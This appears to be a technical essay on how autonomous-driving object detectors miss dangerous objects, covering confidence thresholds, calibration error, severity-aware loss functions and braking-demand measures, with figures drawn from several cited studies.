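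The same data allow a rough comparison by severity. Pedestrians seen from the side are often crossing the road, so they are probably in more danger on average than those seen from behind. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that all eight detectors missed side-view pedestrians more often. For CSP, a detector built for pedestrians, the miss rate was 12.0 percentage points higher for side views at a threshold of 0.5, and 5.8 points higher at a threshold of zero. So about 48% of the extra misses had no matching box, compared with 35% of CSP's misses overall. Five of the eight detectors showed this pattern, including four of the five built for pedestrians, but the other three showed a small difference in the opposite direction. I would treat this as weak evidence that detectors more often produce no matching box when the miss is more dangerous.

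*Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti and Klein, 2026), however, found more unrecoverable misses, as a share of objects, among distant objects, which are usually less urgent. A miss counted as unrecoverable if the detector had no box for the object or only one scoring below 0.1. The result covers KITTI and three non-driving datasets. But many distant objects also had correct boxes with scores between 0.3 and 0.6, which a lower threshold would recover. Below about 0.2, few boxes at any distance matched a real object, so lowering the threshold further mainly added false alarms.

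The most direct evidence on urgent cases comes from Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They trained 44 detectors and tested them on 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, which they calculated as the emergency stopping distance from 30 km/h. With the threshold at 0.01, 37 detectors found every pedestrian, and the other seven each missed one. This suggests that detectors almost always produce some usable box for people who are close and in plain view.

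That result leaves out the people who are hardest to detect. Feifel and colleagues put 932 partly hidden pedestrians into separate categories, whatever their distance, and did not report how many of them had a box at a threshold of 0.01. A child stepping out from behind a parked car would be in one of those categories. Passing a threshold of 0.01 also shows only that a box existed, and a box scoring 0.02 would still be a silent miss at any threshold a car could realistically use.

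### How the settings change the answer

Whether a miss counts as borderline also depends on the threshold and the matching rule. In the earlier example, the pedestrian's box is 0.3 metres too far forward and has an overlap of only 0.33. Suppose the box scores 0.28 and no other box is nearby.

| Matching rule | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centres within 2 metres | 0.25 | Found |
| Centres within 2 metres | 0.3 | Borderline miss |
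| Overlap of at least 0.5 | 0.3 | Silent miss |

In the last row, the box doesn't count as covering the pedestrian, so $s^*$ is zero and no threshold would turn the miss into a detection. But the detector's output is the same in all three rows, and a planner that received this box would probably brake.

Larger errors have the same effect under distance rules. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that a correctly labelled box 1.5 metres off passes at two of the four distance limits in the nuScenes benchmark and fails at the two stricter ones.

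The share of misses with no matching box depends on the threshold, even when the matching rule stays fixed. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data, F2DNet had no matching box for 3.6% of pedestrians. These pedestrians make up 31% of its misses at a threshold of 0.25 but only 9% at 0.75, because the higher threshold adds many misses that do have a box. A study that uses a high threshold will therefore tend to find that few misses lack a matching box.

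A given score also doesn't mean the same thing for every detector. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, set the threshold at 0.5 for two detectors but at 0.98 for Faster R-CNN, which produced many false alarms with high scores. A car scoring 0.9 would count as detected by the other two but missed by Faster R-CNN. Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which each of their detectors missed the fewest nearby pedestrians. That threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same design.

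## Does a detector's confidence say anything about severity?

A confidence score estimates whether a bounding box is right, not how bad it would be to ignore the object inside it. The score and the severity can still be correlated, because some properties that make an object dangerous also make it easier or harder to detect.

### What training rewards

During training, a box that overlaps a labelled pedestrian enough gets a target score of 1 for "pedestrian", and a box on empty road gets a target of 0. (Some newer detectors use the amount of overlap as the target, so a tight box should score higher than a loose one.) A common loss function for penalizing the gap between score and target is the focal loss, which for a labelled object with score $p$ is

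$$FL(p) = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

The usual settings are $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 2$. The factor $(1-p)^{\gamma}$ shrinks the penalty for objects that already score well, so training concentrates on the harder ones. The formula has no term for severity, so a pedestrian who scores 0.3 adds about 0.15 to the loss whether they are 8 metres in front of the car or 60 metres away on the far pavement.

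Severity can affect ordinary training only through which images are in the training set. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) defines a pedestrian as critical if they are within 20 metres and could, in the worst case, collide with the car in less than 1.7 seconds. Only 159 of the roughly 7,700 pedestrians in the paper's nuScenes test images, about 2%, met that definition. If the training images are similar, a detector can reduce its loss a great deal without getting any better at detecting critical pedestrians.

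### Shared causes

Distance links confidence and severity. A pedestrian close to the car fills more of the image, which usually raises the score, and leaves the car less time to react. Lyssenko and colleagues trained two detectors with the ordinary focal loss and measured recall separately by danger:

| Pedestrians | RetinaNet | FCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 88% | 92% |
| Within 20 metres, but with more time to react | 79% | 88% |
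| All others | 44% | 65% |

Higher recall at the same threshold means that these pedestrians generally scored higher when they were in more danger.

Occlusion has the opposite effect. A van that hides a pedestrian until the last moment lowers the detector's confidence and also leaves the car less time to slow down. For FCOS, recall rose with visibility in all three danger groups. The sign of the overall correlation between confidence and severity therefore depends on the scenes. It would probably be positive in recordings of open crossings and could well be negative in a collection of near-accidents beside parked vans.

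*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on indoor robots by comparing the lowest confidence in each camera frame with a risk score for that moment. The correlation was 0.30, so higher confidence went with slightly higher risk. Distance to the nearest obstacle had a much stronger correlation with risk, at −0.61. Confidence also varied with the type of object, averaging 0.87 for people at about 0.9 metres and 0.61 for cabinets at almost the same distance.

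This is weak evidence about driving. The scores came from a vision-language model (a general model that describes images in words), and the recordings last only 65 seconds in total, so the hundreds of frames behind each correlation are mostly near-copies. The analysis also had to leave out frames without a scored detection. One of the four scenes was a descending staircase, which is dangerous but contains no object to put a box around.

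### What calibration measures

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) gives the example that 20% of all boxes scoring 0.2 for pedestrian should contain a pedestrian.

The standard measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the boxes into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of boxes that are correct, and average the gaps:

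$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{precision}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of boxes in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of boxes. Suppose a detector outputs 1,000 boxes that fall into two bins. The first bin has 800 boxes with an average score of 0.3, and 20% of them are correct. The second has 200 boxes with an average score of 0.9, and 85% of them are correct. The gaps between average score and fraction correct are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09.

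"Correct" needs a definition too. *Beyond Classification* (2023) proposes a general one that covers several existing measures, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains how two of them, D-ECE and LaECE, fit in. D-ECE counts a box as right or wrong depending on whether its overlap reaches a set limit. LaECE uses the overlap as a degree of correctness, so a box with an overlap of 0.6 counts as 0.6 correct. Neither measure accounts for where the object is or how fast the car is approaching it.

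Calibration can also fail when conditions change. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) fitted a model that converts a detector's output for each box into a probability that the box is real, using BDD100K, a large collection of American driving footage. When they tested the model on photographs of traffic in fog, 17% of the boxes given a probability of about 9% were real. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tries to correct such errors in 3D detectors by also measuring how much an input differs from the training data.

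### Objects without a box

Calibration error is calculated only from the boxes a detector predicts, so a detector could be perfectly calibrated and still miss some objects every time. On ordinary BDD100K test images, Taylor and colleagues' probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.11 percentage points. But between 11% and 18% of the objects in their tests had no matching box, even though they kept every box scoring at least 0.001.

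One solution is to average over real objects instead. Park and colleagues do this with object-level calibration error, which gives the maximum penalty to an object without a box. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) shows that the unit of averaging changes the estimated error for detectors of people in infrared drone images. But an average over objects still gives the same weight to a pedestrian in the car's path as to one in a distant crowd.

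Planning a path also requires knowing whether the road is clear, and well-calibrated boxes don't give the probability that the space between them is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) addresses this problem with a statistical model of where objects occur.

### Failures that disappear in the average

A low calibration error can also hide misses on objects that do have a box. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves that $m$ confident misses among $N$ cases add at most $m/N$ to a pooled calibration error. Taylor and colleagues' detector produced about 153 boxes per training image. At that rate, their 8,090 test images would give around 1.24 million boxes. If the detector gave a probability near zero to 1,000 boxes on pedestrians directly ahead of the car, those boxes would add at most 0.08 percentage points to the calibration error, which is less than the 0.11 points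 measured.

They might not add anything. Suppose a detector gives 100,000 boxes a score of 0.01:

| Boxes that score 0.01 | Number | Real pedestrians | Share real | Gap from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close ahead, in the car's path | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 49 points |
| Everywhere else | 98,000 | 0 | 0% | 1 point |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0 |

The detector is perfectly calibrated overall, but directly ahead of the car, where errors matter most, a box that scores 0.01 contains a pedestrian half the time. Evaluators would find this only by calculating the calibration error separately for boxes in the car's path. If they include only boxes above the confidence threshold, as some do, they leave out all 1,000 pedestrians.

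### Confidence on the approach to a stop sign

An object usually becomes more urgent as the car gets closer. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study done at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested whether detectors' confidence rises too. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors processed its camera images. The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including trees, graffiti and altered signs.

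A comfortable stop from that speed takes 25.55 metres on a dry road. Vassilev and colleagues wanted the five detectors' average score to reach 0.75 before that point and stay there. In clear weather with nothing in the way, it did. They then describe individual runs that went wrong, including two with a real car:

| Run | Average score at the stopping distance | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
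| Simulated, clear, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Passed 0.75 only within 13.6 metres |
| Simulated, rainy night, same obstruction | About 0 | Reached 0.68 at 16.6 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.6, passed 0.75 at about 12.6 |
| Simulated, clear, sign with altered colour and texture | 0.40 | Reached 0.70 at 22.6 metres, fell to 0.42 at 16.6, steady only from about 8 |
| Real car, 25 mph, person partly hiding the sign | 0 (at 19 metres) | Passed 0.75 at about 13 metres |
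| Real car, 10 mph, person partly hiding the sign | Above 0.75 (at 6 metres) | Had fallen from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres |

The last run shows the clearest reversal. The average stayed above 0.75 from about 28 metres to 12 metres, fell sharply at 10 metres and recovered at 7. The driver had slowed to around 5 miles per hour, and at that speed the car travels from 10 metres to 7 in 1.3 seconds. The car could still have stopped in time, but a planner that had started braking for the sign might have released the brakes. A tracker might keep track of the sign during such a gap.

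In the real run at 25 miles per hour, none of the five detectors found the sign until it was too late to stop comfortably. Their agreement was therefore no evidence that the road ahead was clear.

The method probably exaggerates how abrupt the changes were. Vassilev and colleagues set any individual score below 0.20 to zero before averaging, so a detector that falls from 0.21 to 0.19 lowers the average by 0.04 instead of 0.004. This can't explain the whole drop at 10 metres, though, because an average of 0.15 across five detectors is only possible if at least two of them scored below 0.20.

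The study shows that confidence can fall as urgency rises, but not how often that happens on the road. The failures are selected examples, and many scenarios went well. All five detectors were trained on COCO's everyday photographs rather than driving footage. CARLA's simulated images aren't photorealistic, the real-world evidence consists of two runs, and the only object tested was a stop sign. A production car may also have the stop sign on its map.

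### Selecting boxes by confidence and criticality

If confidence doesn't measure severity, a car could estimate severity separately and use it alongside confidence. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, tried the simplest version on nuScenes. They calculated the criticality of each predicted box from its estimated position and velocity, then kept every highly critical box regardless of its confidence. In one scene, this recovered a bus that the detector had found but scored below its confidence threshold of 0.55.

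But the planned trajectories got worse on average. The study measured them by planning KL-divergence, which compares the path a planner would choose using the detector's boxes with the path it would choose using the true objects, and is zero when the two match perfectly. The best mean divergence for the detector that had missed the bus rose from 79.0 to 81.4, because the rule also let in many boxes with no object in them.

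Their fuller study, *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, uses a compromise with a confidence threshold $\theta$, a criticality threshold $\kappa$ and a correction factor $\lambda > 1$. It keeps a box with criticality above $\kappa$ if its confidence is above $\theta/\lambda$, and any other box only if its confidence is above $\theta\lambda$. With $\theta = 0.65$ and $\lambda = 1.3$, these confidence thresholds are 0.5 and 0.845.

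Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested six detectors, with all objects and with cars only, and recorded the mean, median and worst divergence. The rule beat the best ordinary threshold in 31 of the 36 comparisons. For three detectors, it roughly halved the mean divergence.

Most of that gain seems to come from discarding boxes with low criticality, not from recovering dangerous objects. For the detector that had missed the bus, discarding those boxes alone lowered the mean from 79.0 to 43.8, and the combined rule lowered it only slightly further, to 42.6. The combined rule's best settings for that detector were $\theta = 0.75$ and $\lambda = 1.3$, so even a critical box needed a score of 0.58, higher than the original threshold of 0.55. With those settings, the rule can't recover any object that the original threshold missed. The same is true of the best settings for one of the other five detectors.

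Neither study counts how many critical objects each rule misses, so we don't know how the rules affect severe misses beyond the example of the bus. I would also treat the improvement in trajectories as an early result. Ceccarelli and Montecchi chose the settings and measured the improvement on the same ten scenes, which favours the new rule because it has more settings to adjust. They also note that the divergence measure can't distinguish a harmless change of path from a hazardous one.

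### Setting a ceiling on the threshold

Another approach keeps a single threshold but uses a safety requirement to set its maximum. Feifel and colleagues set the maximum at the highest threshold that still minimises the number of clearly visible pedestrians the detector misses within 22 metres, the car's emergency stopping distance. That distance assumes a slippery road and includes 12 metres for braking, 4 for processing time, and 6 for a margin plus the length of the car in front of its rear axle.

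The ceilings ranged up to about 0.25. The detector that scored best on the usual benchmark had a ceiling of 0.08, while another that scored worse had a ceiling of 0.24. With a low ceiling, the car tends to have to accept more "ghost detections", which are boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. Even the detector with the fewest ghost detections produced 0.48 per image at its ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the pedestrians in the test set. If the next pedestrian scores lower than all of them, the car may miss that person. Conformal methods handle this uncertainty more formally by choosing a threshold to meet a stated miss rate.

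### Putting severity into training

Lyssenko and colleagues changed the loss function itself. They gave each pedestrian a criticality $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, based two-thirds on the worst-case time to collision and one-third on distance, and subtracted it from the exponent in the focal loss:

$$FL_\kappa(p) = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma-\kappa}\log p$$

Recall among the 159 critical pedestrians rose from 88.1% to 90.6% for RetinaNet and from 91.8% to 95.0% for FCOS, or about four and five more pedestrians respectively. Average precision over all pedestrians barely changed. A measure of criticality based on distance alone gave the same recall for critical pedestrians. Training runs of the same design can differ, so gains this small could partly be luck.

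The formula also has a weakness, because its extra weight goes mainly to pedestrians the detector already finds, with almost none for silent misses. At $\kappa = 1$ it multiplies the ordinary loss by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the detector's score. A critical pedestrian who scores 0.9 therefore gets ten times the weight, one who scores 0.5 gets twice the weight, and one who scores 0.02 gets only 2% more. Even so, FCOS improved on critical pedestrians at every level of visibility, including those who were mostly hidden.

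### What a planner can infer from a score

Taylor and colleagues derive a rule for how a planner should use a calibrated probability $p$. Let $\lambda$ now stand for the number of false alarms that are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Keeping a box costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. Keeping it is therefore better when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Their $\lambda$ is the same for every object, but the derivation would also work with a different value for each. Missing a parked car two lanes away might be about as bad as a false alarm, which would make $\lambda$ 1 and the threshold 0.5. For a pedestrian 15 metres ahead in the car's lane, $\lambda$ might be 100, which would put the threshold at about 0.01. The value also depends on how the planner would respond to a detection, since easing off the accelerator for a false alarm does much less harm than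 emergency braking.

In this rule, the score supplies $p$ but does not affect $\lambda$. A score of 0.95 means that an object is probably there, but it may be a harmless parked car. If a box directly ahead scores 0.05, there is probably no object, but slowing down could still be the right decision. The planner has to work out the danger from position, speed and the car's intended path.

The rule also works only if $p$ is accurate for the kind of box in question. In the example with 100,000 boxes, a planner with $\lambda = 50$ would discard every box that scored 0.01, including the boxes directly ahead, half of which contained a pedestrian. If the detector outputs no box, there is no $p$, and the planner needs another reason to slow down, such as a radar return or a parked van that could be hiding someone.

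## Are the missed objects mostly the dangerous ones?

Researchers separate dangerous misses from harmless ones by calculating how hard the car would have had to brake or swerve to avoid each missed object.

### Required braking and steering

The simplest measure is time to collision, which is the distance to the object, $R$, divided by the closing speed, $\Delta v$. Required braking also includes the reaction time $t$. The car covers $\Delta v\,t$ before its brakes act, and braking at a constant rate $a$ then takes another $\Delta v^2/2a$ to remove the closing speed. Setting the total equal to $R$ gives

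$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2(R - \Delta v\,t)}$$

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) approaches a pedestrian standing in its lane. The reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the figure that Kaul and colleagues use for an automated vehicle, and the categories are also theirs:

| Distance | Time to collision | Required braking | Category for braking | Required sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
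| 30 m | 3.0 s | 1.9 m/s² | Safe (under 2) | 0.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 2.9 m/s² | Moderate (2 to 4) | 1.2 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 4.2 m/s² | Critical (4 to 6) | 2.4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | 7.1 m/s² | Imminent (over 6) | 6.9 m/s² |

The car takes one second to get from 20 metres to 10, so if the detector misses the pedestrian for that extra second, moderate braking turns into an emergency stop. At 5 metres the formula gives 25 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve, so Kaul and colleagues cap the result at 10 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road. Speed matters even more than distance because the formula squares it. At 20 m/s, the pedestrian 20 metres away would require 14.3 m/s² instead of 2.9.

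The last column shows the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the pedestrian instead of braking. This is $2y/T^2$, where $y$ is the distance the car has to move sideways and $T$ is the number of seconds left after reacting. The table assumes that $y$ is 1.7 metres, the sum of half the car's width, half the pedestrian's width and a half-metre margin. At 20 metres, swerving requires less acceleration than braking, provided the space beside the pedestrian is free.

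Time to collision can fail to show that a situation is dangerous. If one car follows another at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, even if the car in front has just braked hard. This is one reason measures of criticality disagree so much. In the simulated accidents of Gamerdinger and colleagues, a time-to-collision test identified only 8% of the road users labelled critical.

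Kaul and colleagues therefore include the missed object's own acceleration $b$, which is negative when it slows down. Solving their equations for the required braking gives

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v - b\,t)^2}{2(R - \Delta v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}b\,t^2)} - b$$

This fixes the blind spot but introduces another problem. The fraction is positive whenever the car is closing in on the object, so the result exceeds the object's own deceleration, however far away the object is. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s, 60 metres apart, and the one in front starts to brake at 4.5 m/s². The formula gives a required deceleration of just over 4.5 m/s² for the car behind, which counts as critical. But the front car stops after 11 metres, and the one behind could stop in time by braking at less than 1 m/s². The error arises because the required deceleration is calculated as if the front car kept decelerating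 after it had stopped.

Of the 3,237 misses for which Kaul and colleagues calculated a braking demand above 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision of more than 4 seconds. They take this as a sign that their measure reveals dangers that time to collision doesn't. Some of those misses may be real dangers, but others could be distant cars that were slowing down. The accelerations are also rough, since they come from differences between successive labelled speeds half a second apart in nuScenes.

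### Which misses could lead to a collision

The braking formula uses only the distance along the car's direction of travel. A parked car 20 metres ahead and 15 metres to the side would get the same score as one stopped in the lane at the same distance ahead. Kaul and colleagues therefore score a miss only if it passes a collision test. They tried two such tests.

Their main test is permissive. It draws an ellipse around each vehicle's predicted position and enlarges it over time to cover anything the vehicle might do within moderate limits on acceleration and steering. If the two ellipses overlap at any point in the next five seconds, the object counts as a possible collision. After $\tau$ seconds, each ellipse extends $0.9 + \tau^2$ metres to the side, or 25.9 metres after five seconds. Two cars driving in parallel at the same speed could therefore be 50 metres apart and still count as a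 possible collision. The two cars in the braking example, 60 metres apart in the same lane, also count as one.

The strict test moves the rectangular outline of each vehicle along a single predicted path and checks whether the outlines ever touch. It does not account for either vehicle changing course, as when a parked car pulls out. Neither test uses a map, so neither can distinguish an oncoming car in its own lane from one that is about to cross the centre line.

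The choice of test makes an enormous difference. These are the results for all missed cars and trucks in the nuScenes validation set, added up over three detection systems:

| | Permissive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missed objects that pass | 98% | 2% |
| Missed objects scored | 12,446 | 303 |
| Of these, critical or imminent | 2,946 | 47 |

The permissive figure is clearly too high, and the strict one is probably too low because road users do change course. But 47 is still a lot. The validation set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving, so each system had a critical miss about every three minutes on average. However, missing an object in a single frame is enough to count, and a tracker would have filled in some of those gaps.

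### Results for three detection systems

The three systems were BEVFusion, the laser-based CenterPoint and an older laser detector paired with a tracker called AB3DMOT. Each missed car's rating is its highest braking demand in any frame in which the system missed it. With the permissive test, the results for cars were:

| Dataset | System | Recall | Missed cars | Critical or imminent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
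| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 70% | 3,252 | 696 | 21% |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 67% | 3,554 | 764 | 21% |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 60% | 3,865 | 919 | 24% |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 54% | 9,074 | 2,024 | 22% |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 60% | 8,162 | 1,560 | 19% |
| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 56% | 8,617 | 1,827 | 21% |

So about a fifth of the missed cars were critical or worse by this measure. For trucks, the share was between 23% and 32%.

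About 90% of the critical cars missed on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path, meaning they never came within 1.75 metres of its line of travel while the system was missing them. Their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres. A car approaching from a side street would also count as off the path if the system detected it before it crossed. That leaves around 240 critical misses in the path, about 2% of all missed cars. In one scene, BEVFusion missed three cars that all reached the cap of 10 m/s². Two were on the opposite side of the road, and the third was directly ahead in the vehicle's lane, where a gentle lane change would have avoided it.

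All of this makes the critical share look too high. But recorded driving also hides some of the danger, because the driver could see the objects that the detector missed. In the Argoverse 2 example in which BEVFusion missed a car in its own lane for about 16 seconds, the braking demand never rose above a moderate 2.4 m/s² because both cars slowed down and eventually stopped. An automated car that relied on BEVFusion alone would not have slowed down for the car ahead, and the demand would have kept rising. The braking demand of a miss therefore measures the danger with an attentive driver, which is probably lower than it would have been with the detector in control.

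### Does a better detector leave the worst misses?

Kaul and colleagues attribute BEVFusion's high share of imminent misses to its finding the easy objects first. If they are right, improving a detector would reduce its total number of misses but make a larger share of the remaining ones dangerous.

Their own figures don't support this explanation very well. If it were right, a system that misses few objects should have a high share of urgent misses, but BEVFusion missed more cars on nuScenes than either of the other two systems. On Argoverse 2, its share of critical misses among cars was between theirs.

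The confidence threshold is a more likely explanation, or at least part of one. Kaul and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for all three systems, but a score of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing in each. At that setting, BEVFusion produced 3,440 false car tracks on nuScenes, compared with 36,239 for AB3DMOT and 40,172 for CenterPoint. The threshold was therefore much stricter for BEVFusion, and a lower one would probably have recovered some of the cars it missed. It is unknown whether those would have included the urgent ones. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a fair comparison would require the systems to have equal recall, which means rebuilding all the tracks at every threshold.

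### The missing comparison

On nuScenes, about 22% of the missed cars were critical or worse. The concentration ratio divides that figure by the share of all labelled cars that would have received the same rating, which is unknown because Kaul and colleagues calculated braking demand only for errors. If that share were 22%, the ratio would be 1. It would be 2 if the share were 11%, and 0.5 if the share were 44%. Their test is permissive enough that even 44% is possible.

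Researchers could find out by running the same software once more. They would apply the collision test and the braking formula to every labelled object in every frame, whether or not the system detected it, and then compare the miss rate in frames with a braking demand of at least 4 m/s² with the miss rate in all frames. This would require no new recordings or training.

The comparison would have to be made frame by frame, or at least use a fixed moment at which an object counts as missed. Suppose a system misses a car at 60 metres, detects it at 40, and still detects it when the demand peaks at 12 metres. Kaul and colleagues' method ignores frames with a detection, so it assigns this miss the low demand at 60 metres. If the comparison group used each car's peak demand over all frames, more of its cars would count as critical simply because more frames were included, and the ratio would be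 too low.

Repeating the run at several thresholds and with both collision tests would also be useful, though the strict test might leave too few critical objects for a precise answer.

### Recall among dangerous objects

A few studies do measure how often detectors find dangerous objects. The most useful figures are the recall rates by danger group from Lyssenko and colleagues. Combined with the number of pedestrians in each group, they give a concentration ratio for each detector after ordinary training:

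| | RetinaNet | FCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, critical pedestrians | 12% | 8% |
| Miss rate, all pedestrians | 50% | 31% |
| Concentration ratio | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Both detectors missed critical pedestrians about a quarter as often as pedestrians in general. Some of the 159 critical pedestrians are probably the same person in successive frames, so this ratio is uncertain. But even if the true miss rate for critical pedestrians were twice the measured rate, it would still be only about half the rate for pedestrians in general.

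Much of the difference comes from distance, since all the critical pedestrians were within 20 metres and most of the others were further away. Among pedestrians within 20 metres, the detectors still missed the critical ones somewhat less often than the others, with ratios of about 0.6 for RetinaNet and 0.7 for FCOS. The critical pedestrians were probably closer on average even within that range.

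There are two reasons not to find these numbers reassuring. FCOS reached its high recall with a precision of 32%, so about two of every three boxes it produced were wrong. The nuScenes labels also leave out any object that no laser or radar beam reached, which removes people who are completely hidden at that moment. A child behind a parked van isn't in the data until part of the child becomes visible, so the detector can't be marked down for missing the child before then. (No camera could have seen the child either, but a careful driver might have slowed down for the van.)

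*Risk Ranked Recall* measured something similar on recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. An object poses an imminent risk if it and the car would collide at their current speeds before the car could stop, and a potential risk if they could collide in that time with the hardest possible acceleration and braking. Of 27,973 labelled objects, 952 were potential risks and none were imminent risks. The study counts a potential risk as found if predicted boxes cover 80% of it, whatever their class, but uses the stricter overlap rule for ordinary recall. Its recall for potential risks and its ordinary recall therefore can't be used to calculate a concentration ratio. Comparing results across image sizes avoids this problem. Using smaller images, which makes distant objects harder to detect, lowered ordinary recall more than it lowered recall for potential risks.

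*Safe Perception* (2022) counted misses inside a zone around the car where an object would matter for safety. A laser-based detector missed 90 objects in that zone at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and 20 at a threshold of 0.2. So 70 of the 90 had a box that scored between 0.2 and 0.5, which suggests that many relevant misses are recoverable. But any overlap counted as a detection, so some of those boxes may have been badly placed. In one case, lowering the threshold by 0.1 was enough for the detector to find a truck directly in front of the car.

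Most objects the detector still missed at low thresholds were partly or fully hidden, and the paper argues that these should not cause a safety problem. That is questionable, because a hidden object inside the safety zone could be a pedestrian about to step out. The detector also missed a cyclist in plain view.

More recent figures come from *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which describes a system that makes a first detection pass and then looks again at places where an undetected object would change the car's plan. The paper reports how often the first pass found the decisive object in frames where the car needed to brake. Subtracting from 100% gives the miss rate:

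| Dataset | Missed at the recorded speed | Missed at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15.2% | 28.4% |
| Argoverse 2 | 9.8% | 15.6% |
| Argoverse-HD | 29.6% | 33.3% |

The second look reduced the misses at the recorded speed to between 3.5% and 7.7%. The paper doesn't give the first pass's miss rate for all objects under the same rules, so we can't calculate a concentration ratio from its figures.

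The right-hand column is still informative because the images are the same in both columns and only the assumed speed of the car differs. At twice the speed, the car has to brake for more objects and start braking sooner. The detector misses more of the decisive objects, presumably because they are further away. How well a detector finds dangerous objects therefore depends partly on the car's speed.

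### Re-ranking detectors by criticality

Another approach is to weight every object by its criticality instead of dividing objects into dangerous and harmless ones. The earlier study by Ceccarelli and Montecchi did this for nine detectors, using cars in nuScenes. Each of the three values in their criticality score falls along a curve. For a car at distance $d$, the distance value is

$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\right)$$

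where $D_{\max}$ is the distance beyond which it no longer counts. The other two values have the same form, each with its own limit.

The limits are somewhat arbitrary, so Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried 1,500 combinations. The criticality-weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a box had to be within half a metre of the car's true centre to count as a detection, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 metres off.

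Most of the changes in rank were between detectors that had nearly equal scores in the ordinary ranking. In one of the most extreme examples, the detector with the best ordinary average precision scored 0.874 and the runner-up 0.872. With criticality weights, the runner-up led by 0.891 to 0.884. The two camera-only detectors came last in the ordinary ranking, and they stayed well behind the laser-based ones even in the examples that Ceccarelli and Montecchi selected to show the largest differences. The re-ranking therefore shows that average precision is a poor guide for choosing between similar detectors, but not that a generally good detector can perform very badly on dangerous objects.

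The weighted scores were generally higher than the ordinary ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the detectors find critical cars more often. Part of the increase could come from false alarms, because the weighted score also discounts phantom cars that are far away. The recall half of the score has a flaw as well:

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa'}{\sum_{\text{found}} \kappa + \sum_{\text{missed}} \kappa}$$

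Here $\kappa$ is a car's true criticality and $\kappa'$ is the value calculated from the detector's estimate of the car's position and speed. Suppose a detector finds two cars with a criticality of 0.5 each and misses one with a criticality of 0.9. If it estimates the position and speed of the first two correctly, its weighted recall is 1.0/1.9, or 53%. If it wrongly places both so close that each gets a criticality of 0.9, its weighted recall rises to 1.8/1.9, or 95%, although it still missed the most dangerous car.

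These weights also depend heavily on how near an object is. When $D_{\max}$ is 20 metres, a car driving alongside at the same speed, 10 metres away, gets a criticality of 0.75 even though the two cars aren't getting closer. Near objects are easier to detect, so a measure that weights them this heavily will tend to give detectors good scores.

### Adding injuries and lanes

Braking demand and criticality weights measure urgency, but they don't distinguish between hitting a pedestrian and hitting the back of a lorry. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* makes that distinction. It gives the KITTI scene described earlier a safety score of zero because one of the missed objects was a cyclist who would probably have died in a collision.

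*EPSM* goes further by combining urgency with statistical models of injury. For pedestrians, the chance of death depends on the impact speed $V$ in km/h and the pedestrian's age $A$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,8.0941 - 0.0012V^2 - 0.0525A}}$$

At 50 km/h, this gives an injury probability of about 5% for a 40-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old. The metric converts these probabilities into a severity score, multiplies it by a criticality score based mainly on time to collision, and combines the results for all objects. The worst object counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst four times as much, so that detecting many harmless objects can't make up for missing a dangerous one.

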